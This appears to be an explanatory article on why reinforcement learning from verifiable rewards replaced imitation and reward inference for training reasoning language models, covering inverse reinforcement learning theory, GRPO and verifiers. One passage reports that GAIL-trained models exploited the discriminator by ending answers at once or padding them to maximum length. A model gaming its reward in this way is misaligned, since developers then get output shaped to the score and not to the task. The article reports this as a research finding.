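# Why reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards displaced demonstration-based reward inference for reasoning models

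## Demonstrations, rewards and checkable answers

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model produces several attempts at a question, the program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. From late 2024 onwards, leading AI developers adopted RLVR as their main method for teaching models to reason about mathematics and code. Until then, the usual method was to collect worked solutions and train the model to reproduce them. A smaller group of researchers instead treated worked solutions as evidence of what their writers were aiming at, derived a numerical score from that evidence, and trained models to raise the score.

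### From next words to rewards

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Reinforcement learning researchers would call this program a policy, a rule for choosing an action (here, the next token) in a given situation (the text so far). Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the example "The color of the sky": the policy picks "is", the situation becomes "The color of the sky is", and the policy picks "blue". The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so ten tokens with probability 0.9 each give an answer with probability of about 0.35.

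Models do better on harder questions if they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The same policy generates these steps and the rest of the model's output, token by token, so any training method that shifts token probabilities can also change how the model reasons.

Training starts with pretraining. Developers take a network with random settings and adjust it, over trillions of tokens of text, to give higher probability to the token that came next. The result is a base model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a model continues text in the manner of its training data and has had no training in following instructions. Given a puzzle, it may well produce another puzzle instead of a solution.

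Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the traditional remedy. Developers gather prompts together with good responses, which are called demonstrations whether a person or another model wrote them, and train the model to reproduce them token by token. The calculation is almost the same as in pretraining. For a prompt x and a demonstration y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, SFT raises the sum of

log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

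over all the tokens, where π is the probability that the model gives to the next token. Every token in the demonstration has the same weight. The step on which a proof turns counts for as much as the word "therefore".

Reinforcement learning trains a model on text it has produced itself. The model writes a response, some procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and training raises the probability of responses with high rewards. Rewards can arrive at any step, and the aim is to maximise their expected total. If the only reward comes at the end, the total is that reward. Wang and colleagues show that SFT and reinforcement learning share a formula. Both adjust the log-probabilities of tokens, but they differ in where the text comes from and in the multiplier on each adjustment, which is always 1 in SFT and is computed from the reward in reinforcement learning.

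The rules of a board game supply the reward by determining who wins. Ordinary text has no such rules, so Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a decision problem with its reward missing. They say this applies even to mathematics, where someone still has to assemble the data that a program uses to check answers.

### Where the training signal comes from

In a post that Limboy reproduces, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared the stages of training a language model to the parts of a textbook. The explanatory chapters correspond to pretraining, and the worked problems, which show an expert's full solution, correspond to SFT. The practice problems at the end of each chapter correspond to reinforcement learning. They usually have a final answer at the back of the book but no solution, so a student has to try things until something gives that answer. Karpathy remarked that models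 had trained on a great deal of the first two kinds of material but little of the third.

Besides being copied or checked, worked problems can be used to infer a reward, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) or reward inference. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the expert's solutions as the output of someone who is roughly maximising an unwritten reward. The method estimates that reward, then trains the model on its own attempts, using the estimate as the score. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and produces good behaviour. It depends on a near-optimality assumption, which is that demonstrators come close to maximising the reward, apart from random error.

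Checking requires a verifier, a procedure that decides whether an answer is correct. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, gives two simple cases. In the first, a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20 and writes out its working, with the final answer in a box. A short program compares the boxed answer with 77 and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The stored 77 is a reference answer, a correct result kept without its solution. In the second, the model writes a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the verifier runs it on inputs for which the right outputs are known. Lambert, who helped coin the name RLVR, recalls that the researchers first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. "Verifiable" fits better than "ground truth" because many different programs can pass the same tests, so no single program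 is the true answer.

A fourth source is human comparison. People pick the better of two responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. Wang and colleagues recount that leading laboratories used this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make models such as GPT-4 more helpful and safer. The method uses comparisons rather than worked solutions.

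### Making 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8

A small puzzle shows how differently these signals treat the same problem. The task is to combine the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, each used exactly once, by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so that the result is 24. One solution is

(7 − 8/8) × 4 = 24.

A person with these four cards probably wouldn't find that solution at once. They might begin by adding the eights to get 16, then discover that no combination of 16, 4 and 7 makes 24. Next they might try 7 − 4 = 3, and 3 × 8 is 24, but that leaves an 8 with no way to use it. Only then might they try dividing one 8 by the other. The written solution omits this search. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) observe in *Stream of Search (SoS)* that most of the text used to train language models likewise records the outcome of a decision process but omits the process.

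The omission can be avoided by writing out the search as text. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) prints a search transcript that includes every dead end. Its example is Countdown, a similar puzzle in which the target can vary. To make 10 from 2, 3 and 5, a search program multiplies 2 by 5 but cannot reach 10 with the remaining 3. It goes back and multiplies 2 by 3, which also fails, then adds 2 and 3 to get 5 and adds the other 5 to get 10.

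Finding a solution is much harder than recognising one. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) counts 4! × 4³ = 1,536 ways to order four numbers and place an operator in each of the three gaps, before adding brackets. There are half as many when two of the numbers are identical eights. In May 2023, Yao, Yu and colleagues gave 100 fairly hard puzzles of this type to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model (*Tree of Thoughts*). Checking its attempts required only arithmetic, but with a chain of thought it solved just 4% of the puzzles. In about 60% of its attempts, the first step was invalid or made 24 impossible to reach.

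Suppose a developer uses SFT to train a model on the puzzle and solution above. SFT treats the solution as a string to reproduce. It raises the probability of an opening bracket after the question, then of a 7 after the bracket, and so on. It never evaluates the expression, so if the demonstrator had mistakenly written (7 + 8/8) × 4, which is 32, SFT would have pushed the model towards it just as hard. Training on this example will also tend to lower the probability of other correct solutions, such as 7 × 8 − 4 × 8, because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to 1. The advantage of SFT is that the model can learn from the first example, even if it could never have solved the puzzle itself.

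Reward inference uses the same string to infer what its writer was trying to do. The string is consistent with several rewards, including "reach 24, using each number once", "include a division" and "end by multiplying by 4". A single solution isn't enough to choose among these, but comparing many solved puzzles with failed attempts can rule out many of them. Inferring the right reward has a considerable advantage, because that reward will also favour solutions no demonstrator wrote, such as 7 × 8 − 4 × 8. If the inferred reward favours division instead, training will fill the model's answers with pointless divisions. And if a demonstrator regularly settled for 23, the inferred reward would favour 23.

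A verifier needs only the four numbers and the target. Both are in the question, so it needs neither a worked solution nor a reference answer. The program finds the final expression in the model's response, confirms that it contains 4, 7, 8 and 8 once each, and checks that its value is 24. Both correct solutions earn a reward of 1. The expression 8 × (7 − 4) equals 24 but earns 0 because an 8 is missing. A verifier that checked only the value would reward this mistake throughout training. The reward doesn't depend on how the model found its expression, so a correct answer reached after twenty abandoned combinations earns the same as a lucky guess. The method's weakness is that it needs some attempts to succeed. If every attempt at the puzzle fails, a near miss gets the same reward of 0 as nonsense.

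### What was displaced

Before late 2024, models mostly learned to reason by imitation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, says earlier success depended heavily on "extensive human-annotated demonstrations". DeepSeek had a reason to sharpen the contrast because it was presenting an alternative, but researchers who favour learning from demonstrations give much the same picture. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) observes that in practice such learning takes the form of SFT "almost exclusively", and Fanconi and colleagues call SFT the dominant approach. Some early experiments instead used correct final answers to guide the training of chains of thought. Lambert traces these to 2022 and 2023, well before OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the method prominent. They were either small by comparison or improved the model's mathematics but weakened its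 other abilities.

Explicit reward inference never held a comparable position. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it on models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They offered it as an alternative to SFT, which they described as the dominant component of existing practice. Fanconi and colleagues' research experiments, also on reward inference, used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and came a year after the turn to checked answers had begun. No published account of a leading laboratory's reasoning model from the period presents a reward inferred from demonstrations as its main training signal. Laboratories publish enough about their methods for this absence to be some evidence that none relied on such a reward, but it is not conclusive.

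So "displaced" covers two events. Imitation lost a role it had held, while reward inference never gained the role it might have been expected to take. That expectation comes from the older literature on robots and games, which Sun and van der Schaar review. When a task has demonstrations but no reward, the two standard responses in that literature are to copy the behaviour or to infer the reward behind it.

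SFT and IRL are mathematically closer than this suggests. Wulfmeier and colleagues derive a form of IRL whose objective is the SFT objective plus one extra term, so setting that term's weight to zero gives SFT back. *Beyond Imitation* goes further and argues that, under standard assumptions, SFT is already a kind of reward inference, from which one can extract a reward afterwards. The practical difference is that ordinary SFT doesn't involve extracting that reward and using it to judge the model's own attempts.

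Imitation did not disappear either. Pretraining is imitation on an enormous scale, and RLVR builds on its results. Karpathy, in a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), described RLVR as a "new major stage to add to this mix". But SFT on written solutions stopped being the main way to improve a model's reasoning.

We still have to explain why imitation gave way, and why developers who wanted a reward took it from a verifier instead of trying to infer one from the solutions they already had. An argument that answers the first question may not answer the second. For example, RLVR trains the model on its own attempts, so the model can find solutions that no demonstrator wrote. That might explain why RLVR displaced imitation, but an inferred reward has the same advantage, as the 7 × 8 − 4 × 8 example shows, so there must be another reason it didn't catch on.

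## How a reward is inferred from demonstrations, and what near-optimality means

Researchers had been inferring rewards from behaviour for more than two decades when reasoning models appeared. They had tried it on taxi drivers, simulated robots and video games. They knew from the start that the central difficulty was that the same behaviour fits many different rewards. Every method therefore adds an assumption about how demonstrators choose actions to pursue their goals, and the quality of the inferred reward depends on that assumption.

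### Working backwards from behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, take an expert's behaviour to be optimal and look for the rewards that would make it so. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write this condition in terms of frequencies. Let d(s, a) be how often a policy reaches situation s and takes action a there, with later steps counting for less. Up to a constant factor, the policy's expected reward is the sum of r(s, a) × d(s, a) over all situations and actions, or r·d for short. A reward r is consistent with the expert's frequencies d_E if

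r·d_E ≥ r·d

for the frequencies d of every other possible policy.

A reward of 0 for everything meets this condition because both sides are then 0, and many less trivial rewards meet it too. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy a key issue and suggest picking the reward that most widely separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. This is a rule of thumb, since an expert may have only slightly preferred the chosen action.

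Some of the ambiguity is harmless. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes which policy is best. Nor does potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a situation and removes it on leaving. Other differences do change the best policy, though perhaps only in situations that no demonstration covers. For example, "make 24" and "make the target number" give the same reward on every puzzle whose target is 24 but differ when the target is 10, so more demonstrations with a target of 24 will never distinguish them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, and show that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can help determine it.

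*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) avoids part of the problem by assuming that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, these might be miles of motorway and number of left turns. If the expert averages 10 miles of motorway and 3 left turns per trip, the average reward is 10w₁ + 3w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. A learner with the same averages earns the same average reward whatever the weights are, so it doesn't need to find them exactly. But many policies share those averages, and matching them guarantees only that the learner will do as well as the expert.

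### Allowing for mistakes

In practice no driver is optimal on every trip. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this by modelling the probability of each trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of situations and actions. Of all the probability distributions that match the expert's feature averages, they choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread. This adds no preference that the averages don't require. The result has a simple form:

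p(trajectory) ∝ exp(reward / β)

The temperature β sets how random the expert's choices are. When β is close to zero, the expert almost always takes the trajectory with the highest reward, and when it is very large, the expert picks almost at random. If one trajectory's reward is higher than another's by β, the expert is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. The original formula has no β because rescaling the weights has the same effect.

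This formula is the usual way to define near-optimality precisely. Experts may make mistakes, but a mistake becomes exponentially less likely the more reward it loses, and the best trajectory is always the most likely one.

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the observed trips most probable. Each step moves the weights in the direction of the demonstrated feature averages minus the averages the model currently predicts. If real drivers use more motorway than predicted, the weight on motorway goes up. The adjustments stop when the two sets of averages agree.

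Ziebart and colleagues tried this on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described the road network with 22 features and trained on a fifth of the usable trips. On the remaining trips, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. This comparison measures how well each model predicted the drivers' routes, but not whether those routes were good. A model that also learned the drivers' habitual detours would have scored higher still.

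Hand-picked features work better for describing roads than for describing prose. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, doesn't use them. Instead, a second neural network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the policy's, and the policy earns reward when the discriminator classifies its actions as the expert's. Training alternates between the two networks. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) points out that once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator can do no better than chance, which makes the reward noisy.

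Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), introduced by Fu and colleagues in 2018, uses similar adversarial training to learn a reward that can still be used after that training ends. Fanconi and colleagues adapt this idea to reasoning. They take a classifier's probability D that a token belongs to good reasoning and convert it into a reward of log D − log(1 − D). A probability of 0.5 gives a reward of 0, and 0.9 gives about 2.2.

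Inverse reinforcement learning methods can fail even when the demonstrations are good. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments by Tucker and colleagues in which the leading methods failed on Atari games despite near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. So poor demonstrations can't fully explain why reward inference has seen limited use.

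### The version for language models

For a language model, the trajectory is an answer a to a question q. Training usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π / π_ref) over the model's own answers. Cai and colleagues give the policy that does best under this objective:

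π\*(a | q) = π_ref(a | q) × exp(r(a, q) / β) / Z(q)

Z(q) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The policy π\* is best because the objective can be written as β log Z(q) minus β times the divergence of π from π\*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*. The formula is the maximum-entropy model again, except that it starts from the reference model's probabilities instead of a uniform distribution.

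Inferring the reward means choosing r so that π\* gives the expert's answers the highest possible probability. The log-probability of an expert answer is log π_ref + r/β − log Z. Differentiating with respect to the reward network's parameters gives

(1/β) × (average gradient of r on expert answers − average gradient of r on the policy's answers).

In practice, a developer draws a batch of questions, takes the expert's answer to each and samples an answer from the model. One update raises the reward network's scores for the expert answers and lowers them for the model's. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on the revised reward, and the cycle repeats. As with the taxi drivers, learning stops when the average over the expert's answers and the average over the model's cancel.

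The same formula shows why SFT already counts as a kind of reward inference. Solving it for the reward gives

r(a, q) = β log(π\*(a | q) / π_ref(a | q)) + β log Z(q).

The last term is the same for every answer to a given question, so it doesn't affect which answer scores higher. Any policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, provided it only gives answers the reference model could also give. For a model trained with SFT, this implicit reward is β log(π_SFT / π_ref), which measures how much more likely SFT has made the answer. If r can be any function, finding the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable is equivalent to finding the policy that makes them most probable, which is what SFT does.

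The implicit reward is unreliable for answers that are missing from the data. Suppose SFT on the solution (7 − 8/8) × 4 raises its probability from 1% to 20% and lowers that of 7 × 8 − 4 × 8 from 5% to 1%. The implicit reward is then β ln 20 ≈ 3.0β for the first solution and β ln 0.2 ≈ −1.6β for the second, although both are correct. An explicit reward network can improve on this only if it learns to score an expression by its value rather than its wording.

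Wulfmeier and colleagues add a term to the SFT objective to try to improve generalisation. The term uses an estimate of how much reward is still to come from each point in the text, and penalises any mismatch between a token's log-probability and the change in that estimate when the model adds the token. This links each token to the rest of the answer, whereas ordinary SFT fits each token without regard to what follows.

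### Random error and systematic error

A car goes from one town to another at 30 miles per hour and returns along the same road at 60. Its average speed for the whole journey is 40 miles per hour because it spends twice as long at the lower speed, but many people would say 45.

Suppose that 40 and 45 are the only candidate answers and that the reference model gives each a probability of one half. If demonstrators answer correctly with probability p, the formula for π\* implies that the inferred reward for the right answer exceeds that for the wrong one by

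β ln(p / (1 − p)).

Demonstrators who know the method but make mistakes 20% of the time produce an inferred reward gap of β ln 4, about 1.39β, in favour of the answer 40. If the demonstrators mostly share the misconception and are right only 40% of the time, the gap is β ln(2/3), about −0.41β, so the inferred reward is higher for 45.

If the model trains on this reward with the same β, it reproduces the demonstrators' proportions. But developers want a reward so that they can optimise it further. The last column of the table shows the result when the developer cuts the penalty for diverging from the reference model to one-fifth of β.

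| Demonstrators right | Reward gap in favour of the right answer | Model right after further optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39β | 99.9% |
| 60% | 0.41β | 88% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 40% | −0.41β | 12% |

Further optimisation of the reward inferred from the 80% group removes their slips and makes the model more accurate than they are. For the 40% group, the inferred reward favours the misconception, so further optimisation removes the correct answers.

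Low accuracy alone doesn't cause this reversal. For example, if a question has thirteen candidate answers and demonstrators are right 40% of the time, with their errors spread evenly over the other twelve, each wrong answer has a probability of 5%. If the reference model again treats all candidates alike, the inferred reward for the right answer is higher than for each wrong one by β ln 8, or about 2.08β. Near-optimal demonstrators can therefore be wrong more often than right, as long as they don't favour any particular wrong answer over the right one.

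Kim and colleagues produced this failure in a language model. They built five artificial demonstrators for arithmetic problems that require calls to tools for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers. Each demonstrator could use one tool and made dummy calls in place of the other four, so most demonstrations of any given tool were wrong. The researchers fitted rewards with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested how often the reward ranked a fully correct response above one with a small error. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from a reward that scores every response equally. These demonstrators were deliberately extreme, and competent mathematicians don't fail in this way on routine problems, but the same failure arises on problems where a plausible mistake is more common than the right method.

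### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer the misconception along with the reward and so correct for it. They represent a person as a reward and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the reward and planner produce together.

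A person who answers 45 may want the correct average speed but have a faulty method for finding it. They may want the midpoint of the two speeds and calculate it perfectly. Or they may want to avoid the correct answer and be good at avoiding it. All three explanations fit the same answer. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward. The proof is short, because one can always define a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward.

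Ordinary ambiguity about rewards shrinks as experts demonstrate more tasks, but this kind may not, because an explanation can assume the same bias in every task. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, combined with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, is very simple and fits perfectly, but it is useless as an account of what the person wants. Any sensible combination of planner and reward also has a counterpart of similar complexity with both reversed.

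These results concern an observer who makes no assumptions about how people plan. The paper acknowledges that IRL performs well on many well-specified problems, and its formal claims about simplicity depend on measuring it in a reasonable programming language. It concludes that someone has to supply "normative assumptions", claims about the person's goals or rationality that observation can't provide. Near-optimality is one such assumption. A stored reference answer of 40 also settles what counts as success, so a developer who has it doesn't need to infer that goal from anyone's solution.

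### What it takes to learn from poor demonstrations

Several methods can learn from poor demonstrators, but each uses information beyond the demonstrations. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that models specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, while inferring the person's preferences. This requires knowing which biases to look for. Brown and colleagues describe other methods that need labels separating successes from failures, demonstrations that come mostly from experts, or advance knowledge of which features are good or bad.

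Brown and colleagues' own method, Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation (T-REX), uses a ranking. They argue that standard IRL can't do much better than the demonstrator because it looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations appear near-optimal. If every demonstration shows a robot running slowly, the inferred reward may well favour running slowly. T-REX looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. It adds up the predicted rewards R along each trajectory and models the probability that B ranks above A as

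exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Training adjusts the reward network until these probabilities agree with the ranking. The all-zero reward can't match the ranking because it scores every trajectory the same. If faster runs consistently rank higher, the network can learn to reward speed, including speeds beyond the fastest demonstration.

The robot tests of T-REX used demonstrations from a simulated robot in the early stages of learning to run. Its attempts were ranked by the true reward, and some tests used only the nine worst. The reward network trained on short excerpts from pairs of attempts, labeled by which attempt ranked higher. A new policy then trained on the learned reward. Across these tests and a set of Atari games, T-REX often more than doubled the performance of the best demonstration. It also tolerated ranking errors, and it could replace the ranking with the order in which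 a learner produced its attempts, assuming that later ones tend to be better.

The idea is harder to apply to mathematics. Speed is a matter of degree, but a correct final answer cannot become more correct, so there is less to extrapolate. Anyone who can rank solutions by whether their answers are correct can already check those answers.

Kim and colleagues do not use rankings, which don't help when demonstrators are equally good at different things. Their method keeps a reward only if, under that reward, every demonstrator falls short of the best possible total by no more than a stated amount. In the tool experiment, the resulting reward scored the correct response higher 70% of the time on average, and 75% when the data included all five demonstrators. Besides the demonstrations, the method needs the limit on each demonstrator's shortfall. When nobody knows this limit, they suggest starting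 with a loose one and tightening it while monitoring performance on held-out problems. But measuring performance requires some way to score the answers, which was the original difficulty.

### Language-model experiments in 2024

By 2024 several groups were applying reward inference to language models, mostly to improve general usefulness rather than reasoning. Li and colleagues, in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, argued that learning a reward from human demonstrations improves on SFT alone. Wulfmeier and colleagues cite that work as a first step towards transferring rewards between stages of training. Sun and van der Schaar, in *Inverse-RLignment*, trained a classifier on demonstrations and used it as a reward model. According to Cai and colleagues, the classifier worked well for choosing the best of several sampled answers, but Sun and van der Schaar didn't test it on tasks that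 demand much reasoning or train the classifier and the model against each other.

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared SFT with GAIL and with IQLearn, an IRL method that needs no discriminator and can train on a fixed set of demonstrations. They tested models from Google's T5 and PaLM 2 families on summarisation, English-to-German translation and GSM8K, a collection of school-level mathematics word problems. IQLearn generally matched or beat SFT while producing more varied answers. In translation, SFT scored 32.3 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, and IQLearn scored 34.6 with the setting that did best on separate development data. The researchers describe the T5 gains, including those on GSM8K, as "small but notable".

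GAIL was much harder to use. Because a language model decides when its own answer ends, it could easily exploit the discriminator by stopping at once to avoid negative rewards, and it often wrote up to the maximum length to collect positive ones. The team stabilised GAIL on T5 by starting from a model already trained with SFT and, for summaries, also mixing the SFT objective into the training. On PaLM 2 it remained very difficult to stabilise. GAIL was also slower, taking 451 milliseconds to update the smallest T5 model compared with 189 for SFT, and sampling the model's own answers took about as long again. IQLearn on a fixed dataset needed only 196 milliseconds, so slow training alone doesn't explain why developers passed over every form of reward inference.

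Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested whether the inferred rewards tracked answer quality, using a version of IQLearn that used some of the model's own output. On one summarisation task, the rank correlation between the reward and a standard quality score was 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In translation it was 0.43. The rewards implicit in SFT had correlations close to zero on every task, so IQLearn's extra term clearly added useful information. But on GSM8K, the correlation between IQLearn's reward and a correct answer was 0.17. Comparing this with the other tasks is somewhat unfair, because a correlation with a right-or-wrong score can't reach 1, but 0.17 is still weak. They suggest that the correlation is low because accuracy depends only on the final number, while the inferred reward adds up scores from the entire solution.

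## How training on checked answers works

RLVR replaces the inferred reward with the result of a program that checks the model's answer, so nobody has to estimate the goals of the people who wrote the solutions. A popular algorithm for training on these results is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used for R1.

### One training step

Each step starts with a question and its reference answer, such as the question about the car that drives out at 30 miles per hour and back at 60, where the answer is 40. The model writes a group of separate attempts, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. Some divide the total distance by the total time and end with 40 in a box, while others average the two speeds and end with 45. A program checks only the boxed answer, not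 the reasoning, and gives a reward of 1 for 40 and 0 for anything else.

GRPO then calculates an advantage A for each attempt, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update multiplies every token's term by the advantage of its attempt, where SFT would use 1. This raises the probabilities of the tokens in the four correct attempts and lowers those in the other twelve.

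RLVR moves the model towards 40, even though most of its attempts (twelve) gave 45, because the reference answer does not come from those attempts. If human demonstrators had given the same answers, the reward inferred from them would have favoured 45.

### Keeping each update small

Developers usually make several updates from one batch of attempts. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them into 16 parts, one for each update. By the last update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the attempts. GRPO keeps track of this with a ratio ρ, the current probability of a token divided by its probability when the model wrote it. For each token, the objective is

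min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and training maximises its average over the tokens of each attempt and then over the group. The clip function leaves ρ alone inside the range and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end of the range.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token in a correct attempt had a probability of 0.10. Once its probability passes 0.12, the clipped term stops growing and the token gets no further push. If the attempt was wrong, the downward push ends at 0.08. Taking the minimum matters when earlier updates have moved a token the wrong way. If the token in the correct attempt has fallen to 0.05, the minimum is the unclipped term, which pushes the probability back up.

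Clipping barely lets rare tokens become more likely, since a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, raises the upper limit for this reason. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, which lets a token's probability grow elevenfold and puts no limit on how far it can fall. DeepSeek found that lower values prevented learning from many tokens, while higher ones could make training unstable.

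The last term penalizes drift from a reference model. GRPO estimates the divergence for each token as u − log u − 1, where u is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The estimate is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. If training has doubled the token's probability, u is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set the penalty's weight, β, to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so the penalty restrained only the drift since the last replacement. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops the penalty to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it.

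GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward still to come from each point in the text. These predictions are hard to get right when the only reward comes at the end, particularly if the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO replaces them with the group's average reward. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH, a collection of competition problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close after tuning. GRPO needs less memory and compute and is easier to use, but RLVR doesn't depend on it.

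### Why some attempts must succeed

The advantages depend heavily on how many attempts in the group are correct.

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

When only one attempt in a group succeeds, training reinforces it strongly because success is rare in that group. When all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens when all 16 succeed, but then there is little left to learn. *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only the groups with at least one correct and one wrong attempt.

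A model that solves a question 10% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If it solves the question 1% of the time, the chance is 15%, and at 0.1% it is under 2%. More attempts raise the chance but take more computing time. Even with 64 attempts, the model that succeeds 1% of the time has only a 47% chance.

Changing the advantage formula can make better use of rare successes. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each attempt's difference from the group's mean reward by that mean instead of by the standard deviation, which raises the advantage of a single success in 16 attempts from 3.87 to 15. This method outperformed GRPO on every model and task in the paper's experiments. A question that no attempt solves still provides no training signal.

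RLVR therefore needs a model that can already solve some of the problems, and that ability comes from imitation. DeepSeek notes that R1's base model was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

### Verifiers and their data

A training set for RLVR consists of questions and a way to check the answers. For R1, DeepSeek assembled 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems, 17,000 programming-competition problems and 8,000 bugs to fix in real software. Training on them required no worked solutions.

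The simplest check is answer matching, which compares the model's answer with the correct one, either as strings of characters or with algebra software that recognises x + 1 and 1 + x as the same. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for accuracy and for putting its reasoning between designated tags, with equal weight on each. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

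Verifying code requires a set of tests, and good tests take work to produce. To help prepare training examples for R1, DeepSeek collected several thousand competition problems whose original tests were not public and had a language model write programs to generate new tests. It then used correct submissions to find and remove invalid tests, and selected tests that caught flaws in incorrect submissions. DeepSeek thus used existing solutions to test the verifier rather than as text for the model to imitate.

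If a model writes a proof in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean can confirm that each step follows from the rules. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that this establishes only the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem.

### From STaR to Tülu 3

Training on checked answers is older than GRPO. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman and colleagues prompted a model to write step-by-step solutions and kept those that reached the right answer. When the model failed, they showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then fine-tuned the model on both sets and repeated the process. As *Generative Reward Models* (2024) explains, the method needs questions and answers but no human-written reasoning for them.

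STaR uses SFT for its updates. If 4 of 16 attempts at the car question are correct, fine-tuning on those 4 gives each of their tokens a multiplier of 1 and discards the other 12 attempts. GRPO also learns from the failures by making them less likely. Both methods need the model to get some answers right at the start, and Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could not start improving with STaR even on arithmetic.

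*DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO. DeepSeek used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT, on about 144,000 questions with 64 attempts at each. The model's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K. But the rewards came from another neural network trained to score solutions, rather than from a verifier.

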